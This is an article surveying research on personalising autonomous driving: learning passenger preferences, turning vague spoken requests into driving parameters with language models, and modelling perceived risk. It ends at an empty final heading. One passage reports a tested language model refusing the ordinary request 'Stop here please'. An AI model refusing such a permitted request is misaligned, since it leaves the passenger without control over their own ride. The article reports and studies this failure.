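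In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used software to find a feature that engineers had missed. They kept the engineers' hand-written features and added one that a neural network learned from the person's comparisons. In a driving scenario from earlier research, the extra feature made the software better at predicting people's choices, and the results were different for each user. However, a learned feature has no name, so Katz and colleagues had to do further analysis to interpret what the network had learned. A company would need to do the same before it could explain the car's behaviour to a customer.

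The weighted sum can be too rigid even with the right features. A passenger might dislike both short gaps and very long ones, which no single weight on headway can express. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues replace the sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can fit curves of many shapes and estimates the uncertainty in each part of the curve. Engineers still have to supply the right measurements, and a method that allows more shapes generally needs more answers to choose between them.

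A simpler remedy is to ask people why they chose as they did. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added a follow-up question about which feature mattered in each comparison. In a laboratory study, people preferred the driving style that the software learned this way to the one it learned from comparisons alone. But people can only pick from a list of features, so a passenger who chose because of the lorry cannot say so if "lorry" is not on the list.

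Even a complete list of features may not be enough if the weights change with the situation. Suppose the commuter's weight is 3 when late and 8 otherwise. A car that always uses a compromise weight of 5 will score the two gaps equally, so it may pick the wrong one on either day. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) observes that experts usually tune a planner's weights by hand and keep them the same in every situation, which becomes impractical when a system has to offer many driving styles. It proposes a neural network that adjusts the weights to the situation while an ordinary planner still chooses the path.

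This would help with the driver who wants more room behind lorries or on certain bends, because the car's sensors can detect both, but it would help with the commuter only if the car knew they were late for a meeting. Dividing the evidence by situation also leaves less of it for each one. If a car needs ten answers to learn one set of weights, it needs 80 to learn separate weights for eight situations, unless it assumes that what it learns in one applies to the others.

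### A benchmark for copying individual drivers

Recent research has moved towards cars driven by a single neural network, with no separate weights to adjust. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Person2Drive, to test how well such a car can copy a particular person. They recorded 55 hours of driving by 50 people in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove the same four one-kilometre routes repeatedly, so researchers can separate someone's usual style from the variation between their runs.

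To measure driving style, the researchers chose the ten indicators that differed most between drivers. They compared two sets of drives using a similarity score, where 1 means the indicators have identical distributions. Drives by the same person scored .941 on average, while drives by two different people scored .681.

Dong and colleagues first train a general driving network. They then train a small second network to read a path and a map of the surroundings and output the ten style indicators. Finally, they adjust the general network until the paths it plans produce the same indicators as the target driver's paths. They change only the last part of the general network, which outputs the path, so that the car keeps its general driving ability. They call the second network a "reward model", but it measures how closely a path resembles someone's driving, not whether that person would enjoy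 the ride.

They compared this with three more familiar approaches.

| Method | What it learns from | Similarity to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies the driver's recorded actions directly | .6811 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Infers an objective function from the driver's behaviour | .6591 |
| Preference learning | Learns from comparisons between paths | .6796 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | Matches the driver's ten style indicators | .7055 |

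The paper's method ranked first, but its lead is modest and of uncertain size. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of .6800 for the same method over two routes, compared with .6652 for the car without personalisation. It is unclear why the method's two figures differ. At .6800, it would be level with preference learning and slightly behind behaviour cloning.

The scores are also low. Two different people scored .681 against each other, so if the scores are comparable, a personalised car at .6800 resembles its driver about as much as another driver does. Even a car at .7055 is well below the .941 that people score against themselves. The method does seem to make the car more like its driver, since the score improved for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other.

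Dong and colleagues then asked 50 people to choose between the personalised car and the one without personalisation. On the first route 38 people (76%) preferred the personalised car, and on the second 36 (72%) did. The researchers take this as a sign that the similarity score matches how people perceive driving style.

People may also have liked the personalised car because it drove better, regardless of whose driving it copied. In the Person2Drive tests, the average score on a general measure of driving quality rose from 58.22 to 70.13 with personalisation, although the share of successful runs slipped from 98.9% to 98.4%. To rule this explanation out, the researchers would also have had to offer each person a car trained on somebody else's driving. The study didn't include the cars trained by behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning or preference learning either, so it cannot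 show that people prefer this method to those.

### Is likeness the right target?

A similarity score is convenient because a computer can calculate it from recordings without asking anyone questions. It is a sensible measure for some purposes, such as predicting what a particular driver will do next. But it can be a poor measure of what a passenger wants, because a car that copies the passenger's own driving can get the highest score and still follow too closely for them.

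The benchmark gives some support for personalising beyond a few presets. When Dong and colleagues trained cars on groups of aggressive, normal or conservative drivers and gave each person the closest match, the similarity scores were only about .61 to .62, lower than with no personalisation. But these scores measure success by how closely the car's driving resembles the person's, and a person might be happier with a conservative preset that drives nothing like them.

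Comparisons made from the passenger seat are better evidence of what people want from a ride than recordings of their own driving, though they are slower to collect and depend on assumptions about β. The recordings can supply the first estimate, as Palan and colleagues suggest, provided that the passenger's answers can override it. A stronger test of a personalised car would be to offer each person three rides and ask which they would choose for the next trip: one copied from their own driving, one copied from a stranger's, and one more cautious than either.

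## How does a vague request become a driving instruction?

A passenger could also tell the car what they want, instead of rating rides or comparing clips. But someone who says "I'm late" hasn't specified a speed, a gap or a braking force, and the planner needs a value for each.

A passenger who says "I'm in a hurry" may want the car to go faster where the road is clear, accept a shorter gap when merging, or brake and corner harder. They may want a quicker route with no change in driving style, which is how Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* treats the remark. Or they may only be explaining why they are about to make a phone call.

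These readings change different parts of the objective function. Harder braking means a lower preference weight on comfort, while a shorter gap at the merge means either a lower weight on falling short of the target headway or a target below two seconds. Only the headway changes bring the car closer to other vehicles.

They also save very different amounts of time. If a car follows the same lorry for the whole trip, cutting its time headway from 2 seconds to 1 gets the passenger there one second earlier. Taking the close gap in the merge example saved 6 seconds, and a better route might save ten minutes. Following more closely is a poor response to "I'm late" because it reduces the safety margin and saves almost no time.

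People are imprecise even about where to turn. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) compared one passenger's spoken directions with those from Google Maps for the same 87 manoeuvres. The passenger never gave a distance and almost never named the road, but used phrases such as "right here" in nearly 44% of cases. The data come from only one passenger, but a human driver would probably find such directions familiar.

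### Fuzzy sets: turning a word into a curve

Fuzzy sets, an older method from the 1960s, give vague words a mathematical meaning. If an ordinary set defines "close" headways as those under 2 seconds, 1.99 seconds is close and 2.01 is not, so a car that reacts to close headways would change its behaviour abruptly at 2 seconds. A fuzzy set instead gives each headway a degree of closeness between 0 and 1, using a formula called the membership function.

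Suppose a designer decides that any headway of 1 second or less is fully close, any headway of 2 seconds or more is not close at all, and the degree falls in a straight line between them. For headways from 1 to 2 seconds, the membership function is then

closeness = 2 − headway

The designer adds a rule that when the gap is close, the car should lengthen its headway by 0.6 seconds multiplied by the degree of closeness. All the numbers are illustrative.

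| Headway | Degree of "close" | Headway the car adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 1.0 | 0.60 seconds |
| 1.4 seconds | 0.6 | 0.36 seconds |
| 1.8 seconds | 0.2 | 0.12 seconds |

A degree of 0.6 means that a gap of 1.4 seconds fits the word "close" fairly well. It is not a probability, so it doesn't mean that 60% of passengers would call the gap close or that there is a 60% chance of danger.

The designer can treat "late" in the same way. Suppose a passenger 5 minutes behind schedule is late to degree 0.5. If the target headway is 2 seconds for a passenger who is on time and 1.2 seconds for one who is fully late, the car aims for 1.6 seconds.

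This method captures the gradual way people use such words, and anyone can inspect the curves and rules. But the designer must choose where each curve starts and ends, and may choose badly for a passenger who finds a 2.5-second gap behind a lorry close. The designer also chose to make lateness shorten the headway, which the mathematics doesn't require. The method can't interpret a remark such as "my flight leaves at six" unless someone has written a rule for it.

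### Talk2Drive: a language model in a real car

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can interpret remarks that no one wrote a rule for. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early field trial of this idea at Purdue University, with a system called Talk2Drive.

Speech-recognition software transcribes the passenger's words. The system adds a written description of the situation, including the speed limit, the weather and the speed of the vehicle ahead. It sends both to GPT-4, a language model running on remote computers, which returns a short program that sets the car's target speed and adjusts how the car follows its path. Before running the program, the car checks the program's format and values, and blocks any target speed above the limit.

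Designers still make choices, but they now make them in the instructions for the language model. These instructions include worked examples. In one, "You drive too aggressively" counts as a request to slow down and not change lanes.

In the trial, people sat in the driver's seat, gave spoken commands and took over if they were unhappy with the result. They didn't know whether they were using Talk2Drive or a simpler system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". The motorway tests took place at a proving ground.

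| Type of command | Example | Takeovers with keywords | Takeovers with Talk2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Drive as fast as you can" | 33% | 7% |
| Strong hint | "You are driving too conservatively" | 63% | 20% |
| Mild hint | "I feel a bit motion-sick right now" | 77% | 31% |

The improvement is large, but the keyword system was easy to beat on hints because it can do little with a remark that contains no keywords. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants. Even with Talk2Drive, people took over in nearly a third of the motorway drives that involved mild hints.

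Talk2Drive also keeps a record of each user's commands and later feedback. One example in its instructions pairs "I'm on my way to the urgent care" with the comment that the resulting drive was a little too fast. In a parking-lot test with three drivers, using this record reduced takeovers from 14–29% of drives to 7–18%. If a user gives different feedback after similar commands, the system gives priority to the latest feedback. This is much cruder than estimating weights from many choices, and feedback given in a bad mood could change the next ride.

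GPT-4 took about 1.6 seconds to respond, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 44 metres. That delay is acceptable for a general change of driving style but not for a request about the next exit.

### Does a better language model solve the problem?

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested Talk2Drive's software outside the car with 30 spoken commands and four language models. The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turned speech into a driving command in 1.8 seconds on average. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which produces intermediate reasoning before answering, once took 105 seconds.

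Some interpretations were also worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the request "Stop here please". All four models and the software's own keyword rules turned "Please speed up" into a lane change to the left. When the speech recognition produced no text from "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a lane change to the left. Thirty commands are too few to show how often such errors would occur, and Feakins and colleagues present these cases only as evidence that they can happen.

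The Purdue group dealt with the delay by putting a smaller model in the car, as described in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The model uses camera images as well as speech to adjust how sharply the car corrects its speed and steering while following a path that other software has planned. Saying "I'm late" can make the car accelerate more briskly, but can't make it pick a different gap in traffic. The researchers report up to 76.9% fewer takeovers in real driving.

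Some later tests use real driving data without a passenger in a moving car. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims to be the first real-world study to show that detailed passenger instructions can measurably change a planned path. It also found that phrasing and clarity affected the result. *Vision and Language* (2026), which uses the same planner and instructions, explains the method. Annotators watched recorded drives and wrote what a taxi passenger might have said to cause the movement they saw. The planner then produced a path with and without that instruction. Comparing the two paths can show that the words influence the plan, but not whether a passenger would have been happy with the new path.

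### How Drive My Way combines habits and requests

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses both a person's remarks about the current trip, such as "I'm late", and their usual driving style, which may last for years. Its core is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions.

The researchers recruited 30 drivers, who filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove 20 simulated scenarios, such as merging, overtaking and reacting to a pedestrian.

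One network converts each driver's questionnaire into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their profile. A second network does the same for recordings of that person's driving. Training makes a driver's two lists more similar to each other and less similar to other drivers' lists. The system can then estimate a new user's driving style from the questionnaire alone and imitate it.

The short-term part starts from a set of written instructions. For each of the 20 scenarios, there are nine: conservative, neutral and aggressive requests, each phrased at three levels of directness. The researchers then need a reward that defines good driving under each instruction. It has the form

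reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision is at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is 1 at a preferred speed and falls as the car's speed moves away from it. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

A language model such as GPT-5 reads the instruction and a description of the scenario and proposes the three weights, the time-to-collision threshold, the preferred speed and the comfort limits. The researchers set upper bounds for each style in advance, and experts review the proposals.

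The last step is reinforcement fine-tuning, which adjusts a network that can already drive. The network generates four possible responses to the same situation, the reward formula scores them, and training makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. Much of the original driving remains. The personalised part adds changes in speed and steering to the action the original network would have taken.

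### What happened when the instruction was aggressive

Wang and colleagues tested the system on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes, and ended a run as soon as the car collided with anything.

| Instruction | Efficiency | Comfort | Driving score | Successful routes | Average distance to vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 281.56 | 21.62 | 79.50 | 67.36% | 26.37 m |
| Neutral | 244.98 | 28.67 | 82.03 | 70.95% | 27.60 m |
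| Conservative | 237.06 | 34.62 | 82.72 | 71.56% | 30.05 m |

Drive My Way responds much more strongly to requests than the original network, which lacks the personalised training. With Drive My Way, aggressive instructions gave 18.77% higher efficiency and a 3.89% lower driving score than conservative ones. The original network's efficiency changed by only 3.70% between the two styles.

The paper describes this as adapting while preserving overall performance, but the success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, or about four more failed routes in every hundred. The success rate doesn't separate crashes from other failures. Even at its most aggressive, the personalised car did slightly better than the original network, which succeeded on about 66% of routes whatever the instruction.

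Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the system's imitation matched each driver's recorded driving. For the four drivers in the main results, the average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. Two of those drivers were not in the training data, which suggests that the questionnaire provides some useful information about driving style.

But the evaluators rated how closely each imitation resembled the driver, which doesn't show that the drivers would want to ride in these cars. They also compared each driver only with the imitation of that driver. A stricter test would have included imitations of other people, to see whether evaluators could pick out the right one. A separate automatic measure, using 12 routes per person, checked only whether the imitation fell into the right group of similar drivers.

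### Should a remark about being late change a safety margin?

Drive My Way uses a looser time-to-collision threshold in training for aggressive instructions, and its instruction set includes indirect requests, such as a remark about running late. A passenger who mentions being in a hurry can therefore get driving that was trained with that looser threshold, without having said anything about safety.

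This can matter a lot. For example, suppose the car can take either a close gap, with a time to collision of 2 seconds and an efficiency of 0.9, or a wider gap, with a time to collision of 4 seconds and an efficiency of 0.5. Both are comfortable. The gaps, thresholds and second set of weights are illustrative, but the first set comes from a version of the system that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Threshold | Weights (safety, efficiency, comfort) | Reward for close gap | Reward for wider gap |
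|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.615 | 0.825 |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.965 | 0.825 |
| 3 seconds | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.740 | 0.700 |

In the first row, the close gap fails the safety test and the wider gap scores higher overall. In the second, the looser threshold gives both gaps a full safety score, so the faster option scores higher overall. In the third, the threshold is back at 3 seconds, but the close gap still scores higher because efficiency has more weight. A fixed threshold would not protect the margin if a remark could still lower the weight on safety.

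The experiment with fixed weights supports this. When only the thresholds varied with the style of instruction, the success rate was almost the same for aggressive instructions (70.97%) and conservative ones (71.05%), and the average distance to the vehicle ahead differed by less than half a metre. Success dropped only when the weights changed too, so the looser threshold alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But a few dangerous moments may not show up in the averages, and the paper doesn't publish the threshold values.

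The formula also applies only during training. Afterwards, the network chooses actions without calculating the reward, so even a strict threshold only makes unsafe actions less likely. To rule them out, the car would need a separate check while it drives.

### Can the car work out why the passenger is in a hurry?

A human taxi driver would interpret "I'm late" partly by looking at who said it. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes Intent2Drive, a framework that tries to do the same. Its inputs include the passenger's words, emotional and physical state, posture, background and situation. A language model uses these to infer the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, travel preference and tolerance for risk, then outputs a destination and one of three driving styles: aggressive, standard or conservative.

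The researchers' examples show why urgency alone is a bad guide to driving style. A mother needs to reach a hospital urgently after a family accident, but she is holding a one-month-old baby and wants a gentle ride, so the correct style is conservative. An executive rushing to catch a flight doesn't mind some bumps, so the correct style is aggressive.

Luo and colleagues collected descriptions of trips from 226 adults and tested the model on 240 of them. The model got 51% of the destinations and driving styles right when it had only the passenger's words, and 83% when it had all the information.

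Most of that gain came from the last input the researchers added, a written description of the situation. In some of the published examples, this description nearly states the answer. In one, a tired housekeeper is "seeking a smooth and restful trip home". A real car would have to work that out from cameras and microphones, which the researchers haven't tried. Many passengers might also object to being watched so closely.

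Even a correct label does not specify exactly how a passenger wants the car to drive. Luo and colleagues note that two people who both want an "aggressive" ride may disagree about following distance, acceleration or overtaking. The researchers tested the planner only in simulation, so no passenger has yet judged whether the drive matched what they meant.

### Fixed limits, bounded adjustment or a question

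Intent2Drive handles safety differently from Drive My Way. The inferred style changes how the planner pursues its goal, but the planner's existing safety constraints stay the same. Fixed constraints are useful because the car can stay within them even if it completely misreads a passenger.

However, a fixed limit constrains only the quantities it covers. Talk2Drive blocked target speeds above the speed limit, but when its car did not yield at an intersection, the time to collision averaged 0.94 seconds. Cui and colleagues treat anything below 1.5 seconds as critical because a driver would have too little time to react. They write that these cases were above the threshold, but their table shows otherwise. The human drivers they used for comparison also fell below the threshold, at 1.14 seconds.

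With bounded adjustment, a passenger's words can change a setting only within a fixed range. Drive My Way sets such bounds, but they vary by driving style, so an aggressive request also changes the bounds. A safer version would apply the same minimum safety standard to every passenger. The planner would discard every path that falls below it and use the passenger's request only to rank the rest.

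At the merge, a minimum headway of 1 second would rule out the 0.8-second gap, and a late passenger would wait the extra 6 seconds whatever they said. A minimum of 0.7 seconds would allow the gap, and the passenger's remark could then determine whether the car takes it. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but they can do so in advance, using crash data, without guessing what anyone meant.

The third option is to ask the passenger. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi assistant that restates every request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and waits for the passenger to confirm. This would let a passenger who mentioned being late only in passing decline to go faster. But a passenger who agrees to "drive faster" hasn't specified how much faster, or whether smaller gaps between vehicles are acceptable. They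 may also misjudge the risk they are agreeing to.

Confirming everything would soon become tiresome, so other systems try to ask only when necessary. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) sorts commands to robots into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, and asks about the ambiguous ones. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving. Its software estimates the probability that a command is an explicit request to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. It refuses the command at 0.8 or above and holds it for clarification between 0.2 and 0.8. "I'm late" is not an explicit request for any of these, so the software would probably accept it without clarification, even though its meaning is unclear.

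Designers can't assume that a language model will ask for clarification without being told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which studied general questions rather than driving, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to check for ambiguity. Without that prompt, they rarely ask for clarification, and they ask even less often when they have background information. A car's software would usually supply plenty of this information.

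The car should probably keep a fixed minimum for safety margins, adjust comfort and route freely, and ask a question only when the possible meanings would lead to noticeably different trips. If a passenger says "I'm late", the car could ask whether they want a faster route or a brisker ride. But if a passenger says "Stop here please", the car should immediately start looking for a safe place to pull over and ask for details on the way, because a passenger who feels ill may not be able to wait for a confirmation.

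## How can a car account for risk as people feel it?

A passenger frightened by the car may ask it to stop, even if they were never in much danger. The measured risk of a manoeuvre combines the chance of harm with its severity, and engineers estimate it from crash records, sensor data and physics. Perceived risk is how dangerous the same manoeuvre feels to a person. If a planner controls only measured risk, passengers can have a safe ride and still not want to ride again.

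As an illustration, suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) approaches a stationary queue, with nobody close behind. A cautious human driver would start braking 100 metres away, which takes a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s². The car's sensors detect the queue early, but its planner starts braking only at 45 metres. That takes 4.4 m/s², which is firm but well within the tyres' grip on a dry road. For almost three seconds after the cautious driver would have started braking, the passenger watches the queue approach at full speed and can't tell whether the car has detected it.

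People can also feel safe when they aren't. A passenger may be relaxed as the car drives past a row of parked vans, although a child could step out from between them.

A car's driving style affects how frightening a hazard feels. In a simulator experiment reported in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, a crossing pedestrian doubled people's loss of comfort, but only when the car drove dynamically. To use such findings, a planner needs a formula that predicts how dangerous a manoeuvre will feel.

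### Time headway and time to collision

The simplest formulas use time headway and time to collision, both of which the car already measures. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the car and the vehicle ahead would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

Time headway and time to collision capture different dangers. A car following a lorry at the same speed with a headway of 0.8 seconds has no finite time to collision, because the gap isn't shrinking, but most people would find it too close. A car doing 30 m/s that is 60 metres behind a lorry doing 10 m/s has a comfortable-looking headway of 2 seconds, but it will hit the lorry in 3 seconds if neither changes speed.

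A simple model of perceived risk adds the two:

perceived risk = A / headway + B / time to collision

With illustrative weights of A = 1 and B = 4, following closely scores 1.25, and closing in on the slow lorry scores 0.5 + 1.33 = 1.83.

People tolerate different levels of risk, so some models set thresholds for each person. *A risk-based driver behaviour model* (2024) does this for time headway and for time to line crossing, the seconds until the car would drift over its lane marking. But neither measure accounts for a wall close to the road or a cyclist in the next lane, so a planner that relies on them needs a separate rule for each kind of situation.

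### The driver's risk field

In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) proposed a single formula for many situations. They started from an older theory that defines perceived risk as how likely a driver believes an event is, multiplied by how bad it would be.

Their software lays a grid over the road and makes two maps. One gives each grid point a cost for how dangerous it would be for the car to be there. The other, the driver's risk field, represents how strongly the driver believes the car could end up at that point within the next few seconds. The software multiplies the two maps point by point and adds up the results:

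perceived risk = sum of (cost × field) over all grid points

The value of the field at a point is

field = a × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the point's sideways distance from the path the car will take if the steering stays as it is. The height a and the width σ (sigma) depend on s, the distance along that path:

a = p × (s − v × t)²

σ = (m + k × |δ|) × s + c

Here v is the car's speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and δ (delta) is the steering angle. The constants p, m and k describe the driver, and c is a quarter of the car's width. The field ends at the look-ahead distance, v × t.

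If the driver looks 3 seconds ahead (an illustrative value), the field reaches 60 metres at 20 m/s, and a stopped car 30 metres ahead has a weight of p × (30 − 60)² = 900p. At 30 m/s the field reaches 90 metres, and the car's weight rises to p × (30 − 90)² = 3,600p. Driving 50% faster therefore makes the stopped car feel four times as risky.

Because the field has a width, σ, objects near the car's path add to the perceived risk even if the car is not going to hit them. An object two widths to the side of the path has about 14% of the weight it would have on the path, so a row of parked cars beside the lane raises the perceived risk. The field also widens as the driver turns the wheel, because steering is less precise in a tight turn.

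In Kolekar and colleagues' model, the driver aims for a desired speed and changes course or slows down only when this risk would exceed a threshold, rather than trying to minimise it. Real drivers similarly let the car wander a little within its lane instead of following the exact centre.

To find realistic constants for the model, the researchers asked one 25-year-old volunteer to drive a simulated track 20 times, ten normally and ten faster. They ran the model in seven kinds of situation, such as bends, narrow lanes and overtaking, and compared its behaviour with published studies of human drivers. Like people, the model slowed for tighter bends and narrower lanes, moved away from parked cars, and kept a nearly constant time gap to the car ahead, whatever that car's speed.

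Unlike a human driver, the car didn't return fully to its own lane after overtaking, because the formula treated the two lanes as one wide road. Kolekar and colleagues also expect it to speed up at intersections because there is more open road, whereas a person would slow down.

These tests compared general trends and concerned how people drive, not how they feel as passengers. The shape of the field has some link to feelings, because the researchers based it on an earlier experiment in which drivers rated the risk of passing obstacles. But those drivers were steering, and someone with no control over the car may feel differently about the same obstacle.

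The original field also extends only forwards, so a lorry close behind adds nothing to the calculated risk. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) uses a version that includes vehicles behind the car.

### What happens when researchers ask people how they feel

*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) introduces PCAD, a model of the risk perceived by people supervising a Level 2 system. PCAD treats perceived risk as the difficulty of avoiding a possible collision. The risk is higher the further the car's current speed and direction are from safe ones, and the model also accounts for how severe the collision would be. PCAD generally predicted perceived risk better than three earlier models on two datasets, but it took longer to compute.

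The largest test came two years later. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed videos of 105 simulated motorway events to 2,164 people. In these events, another vehicle might brake hard or cut in, or the automated car might merge into dense traffic. The researchers split each video into six-second clips, and people rated the most dangerous moment of each from 0 to 10, producing 141,628 ratings.

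One rating per clip doesn't show how perceived risk rose and fell, so the researchers estimated a curve of it over time. They assumed that each manoeuvre, such as a lane change, sets off a response that rises quickly and fades slowly. Software then adjusted the size of each response until the curve's peak in each clip matched the rating. They checked the method on nine events from a simulator study in which 25 people had reported their perceived risk continuously. The estimated curves differed from the reported ones by 0.29 points on average.

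The curves show why a single score can mislead. In one clip, the car followed another closely throughout. In a second, the car ahead braked suddenly. Perceived risk peaked at almost the same level in both, 5.41 and 5.11, but averaged 5.41 in the first and only 2.78 in the second. A planner that penalises only the peak would treat the two as nearly equal, even though perceived risk stayed high throughout the first.

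The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements, using the same events they used to fit PCAD and the driver's risk field. On events not used in training, the network's average error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driver's risk field. This suggests that simple formulas miss much of what people respond to, but it doesn't mean that the ideas behind the two formulas are wrong, because the network was far more flexible than either.

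For example, while perceived risk was rising, the network gave more weight to signs of conflict, such as how quickly the gap was closing. It shifted weight to speed and spacing as risk fell, which a formula with fixed weights can't do.

The network was less accurate on types of event missing from its training data, though a few examples of the new type helped. He and colleagues also warn that viewers of a video can't feel the car move or take control of it. Their results describe the average viewer, and they did not compare perceived risk with the actual chance of a crash.

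Some of the newest risk models don't use people's ratings of risk. *DRIFT* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) treats risk like smoke that hazards add to a map of the road, where traffic carries it along and it spreads out and fades. The model also adds risk in areas hidden by large vehicles, which would help with a child behind a van. In recordings of real traffic, 89% of lane changes went towards an area with lower modelled risk, compared with 82% for the next best model. But drivers also change lanes to go faster or reach an exit, and nobody asked these drivers how they felt.

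*MC-Risk* (Link, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model related to the driver's risk field on simulated collisions. The model scored 68.6% for identifying the road users who posed a danger, only slightly better than the 65.7% scored by a rule that flags everyone within a fixed distance. Such a model may be useful for avoiding crashes, but the test did not measure perceived risk.

A car could also try to measure fear directly. The simulator experiment on facial emotion recognition found that expressions were not a reliable sign of perceived risk. A neural network matched people's risk ratings well using the car's motion and the passenger's skin conductance, which changes with sweating. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses brain signals and had usable data from 11 people, but few taxi passengers would agree to wear the electrodes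 it requires.

### Three attitudes to the same risk

A passenger can accept a car's estimate of the chance of a loss and still disagree with its choice about whether to take the risk. Suppose the car is at a merge and can wait 6 seconds or go now. Going now has a 1% chance of a loss, perhaps a scraped bumper, that the passenger considers as bad as 300 seconds of delay. These numbers are illustrative.

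The usual approach is to minimise the expected cost, which is the average over many repetitions. Going now has an expected cost of 0.01 × 300 = 3 seconds, which is less than 6 seconds, so the car goes.

A more cautious planner could consider only tail risk, the risk of bad outcomes. One common measure averages the worst 5% of outcomes. Of the worst five merges in 100, one loses 300 seconds and the other four lose nothing. Their average loss is 300 / 5 = 60 seconds, so the car waits.

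Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people really choose, gives a third answer. In this theory, people don't use probabilities at face value but convert them to decision weights. For a loss with probability p, the weight is

weight = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ (gamma) for losses at 0.69, based on people's choices between gambles. With that value, a probability of 1% gets a weight of about 4%. The full theory also adjusts how bad a loss feels, but if the 300 seconds are left unadjusted, going now has a weighted loss of about 12 seconds, so the passenger would rather wait.

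| Attitude | Cost of going now | Choice | Chance of loss above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 3 seconds | Go | 2% |
| Prospect theory | about 12 seconds | Wait | about 0.36% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 60 seconds | Wait | 0.1% |

As the last column shows, a car that minimises expected cost would accept a chance of loss 20 times higher than one that minimises the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes.

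Prospect theory doesn't always predict that people will be more cautious. The same formula gives a 90% chance of a loss a weight of about 77%, so people may gamble on avoiding a very likely loss.

### Inferring someone's attitude from their choices

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people minimise expected cost. If a driver waits at this merge, the software has to infer that they consider the loss at least as bad as a 600-second delay, because 0.01 × 600 = 6. That inference is wrong for a driver who considers the loss as bad as a 300-second delay but judges each option by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, which gives rare events more weight.

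A second choice can distinguish a driver who minimises expected cost from one who averages the worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose the chance of loss falls to 0.2% and the wait is still 6 seconds. The first driver, who values the loss at 700 seconds, now goes because the expected cost is 1.4 seconds. The second still waits because the average of the worst 5% is 12 seconds. A third driver, who follows prospect theory and values the loss at 300 seconds, also goes, at a weighted cost of about 4 seconds. To tell the third driver from the first, the software would need to see choices where a loss is likely.

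In 2017 Majumdar and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. The method infers both a person's cost function and their attitude to risk, which can lie anywhere between minimising expected cost and planning for the worst case. They tested it on ten people playing a simulated driving game. The players ranged from highly cautious to neutral about risk, and the method matched their behaviour better than one that assumed everyone was neutral.

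That range leaves out people who take more risk than expected cost would justify, such as a driver who gambles on beating a light that will probably turn red. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020) uses prospect theory to cover them. Its risk-aware model keeps the noisy-choice model's assumption that people sometimes err, but replaces the real probabilities with decision weights.

In one of their user studies, people decided whether to accelerate or stop at a yellow light. In another, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups into either a stable tower or a more efficient one that might fall. The risk-aware model predicted people's choices under uncertainty better than the noisy-choice model did. The researchers also found that robots using the risk-aware model could work with people more safely and efficiently.

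Both studies are several years old, and both used games or simple tasks in which nobody could get hurt. Later research has addressed parts of the problem. He and colleagues collected far more judgements, but they studied how dangerous events feel to people on average, not how much risk each person would accept to save time. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys neural networks that incorporate theories of risk perception to simulate traffic more realistically.

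A passenger's choices alone still can't distinguish strong caution from a mistaken belief about danger. A passenger who minimises expected loss but believes the 1% chance is 4% also arrives at an expected loss of 12 seconds and waits. The difference affects how the car should respond to the passenger's fear.

### Should the car act on a fear that is out of proportion?

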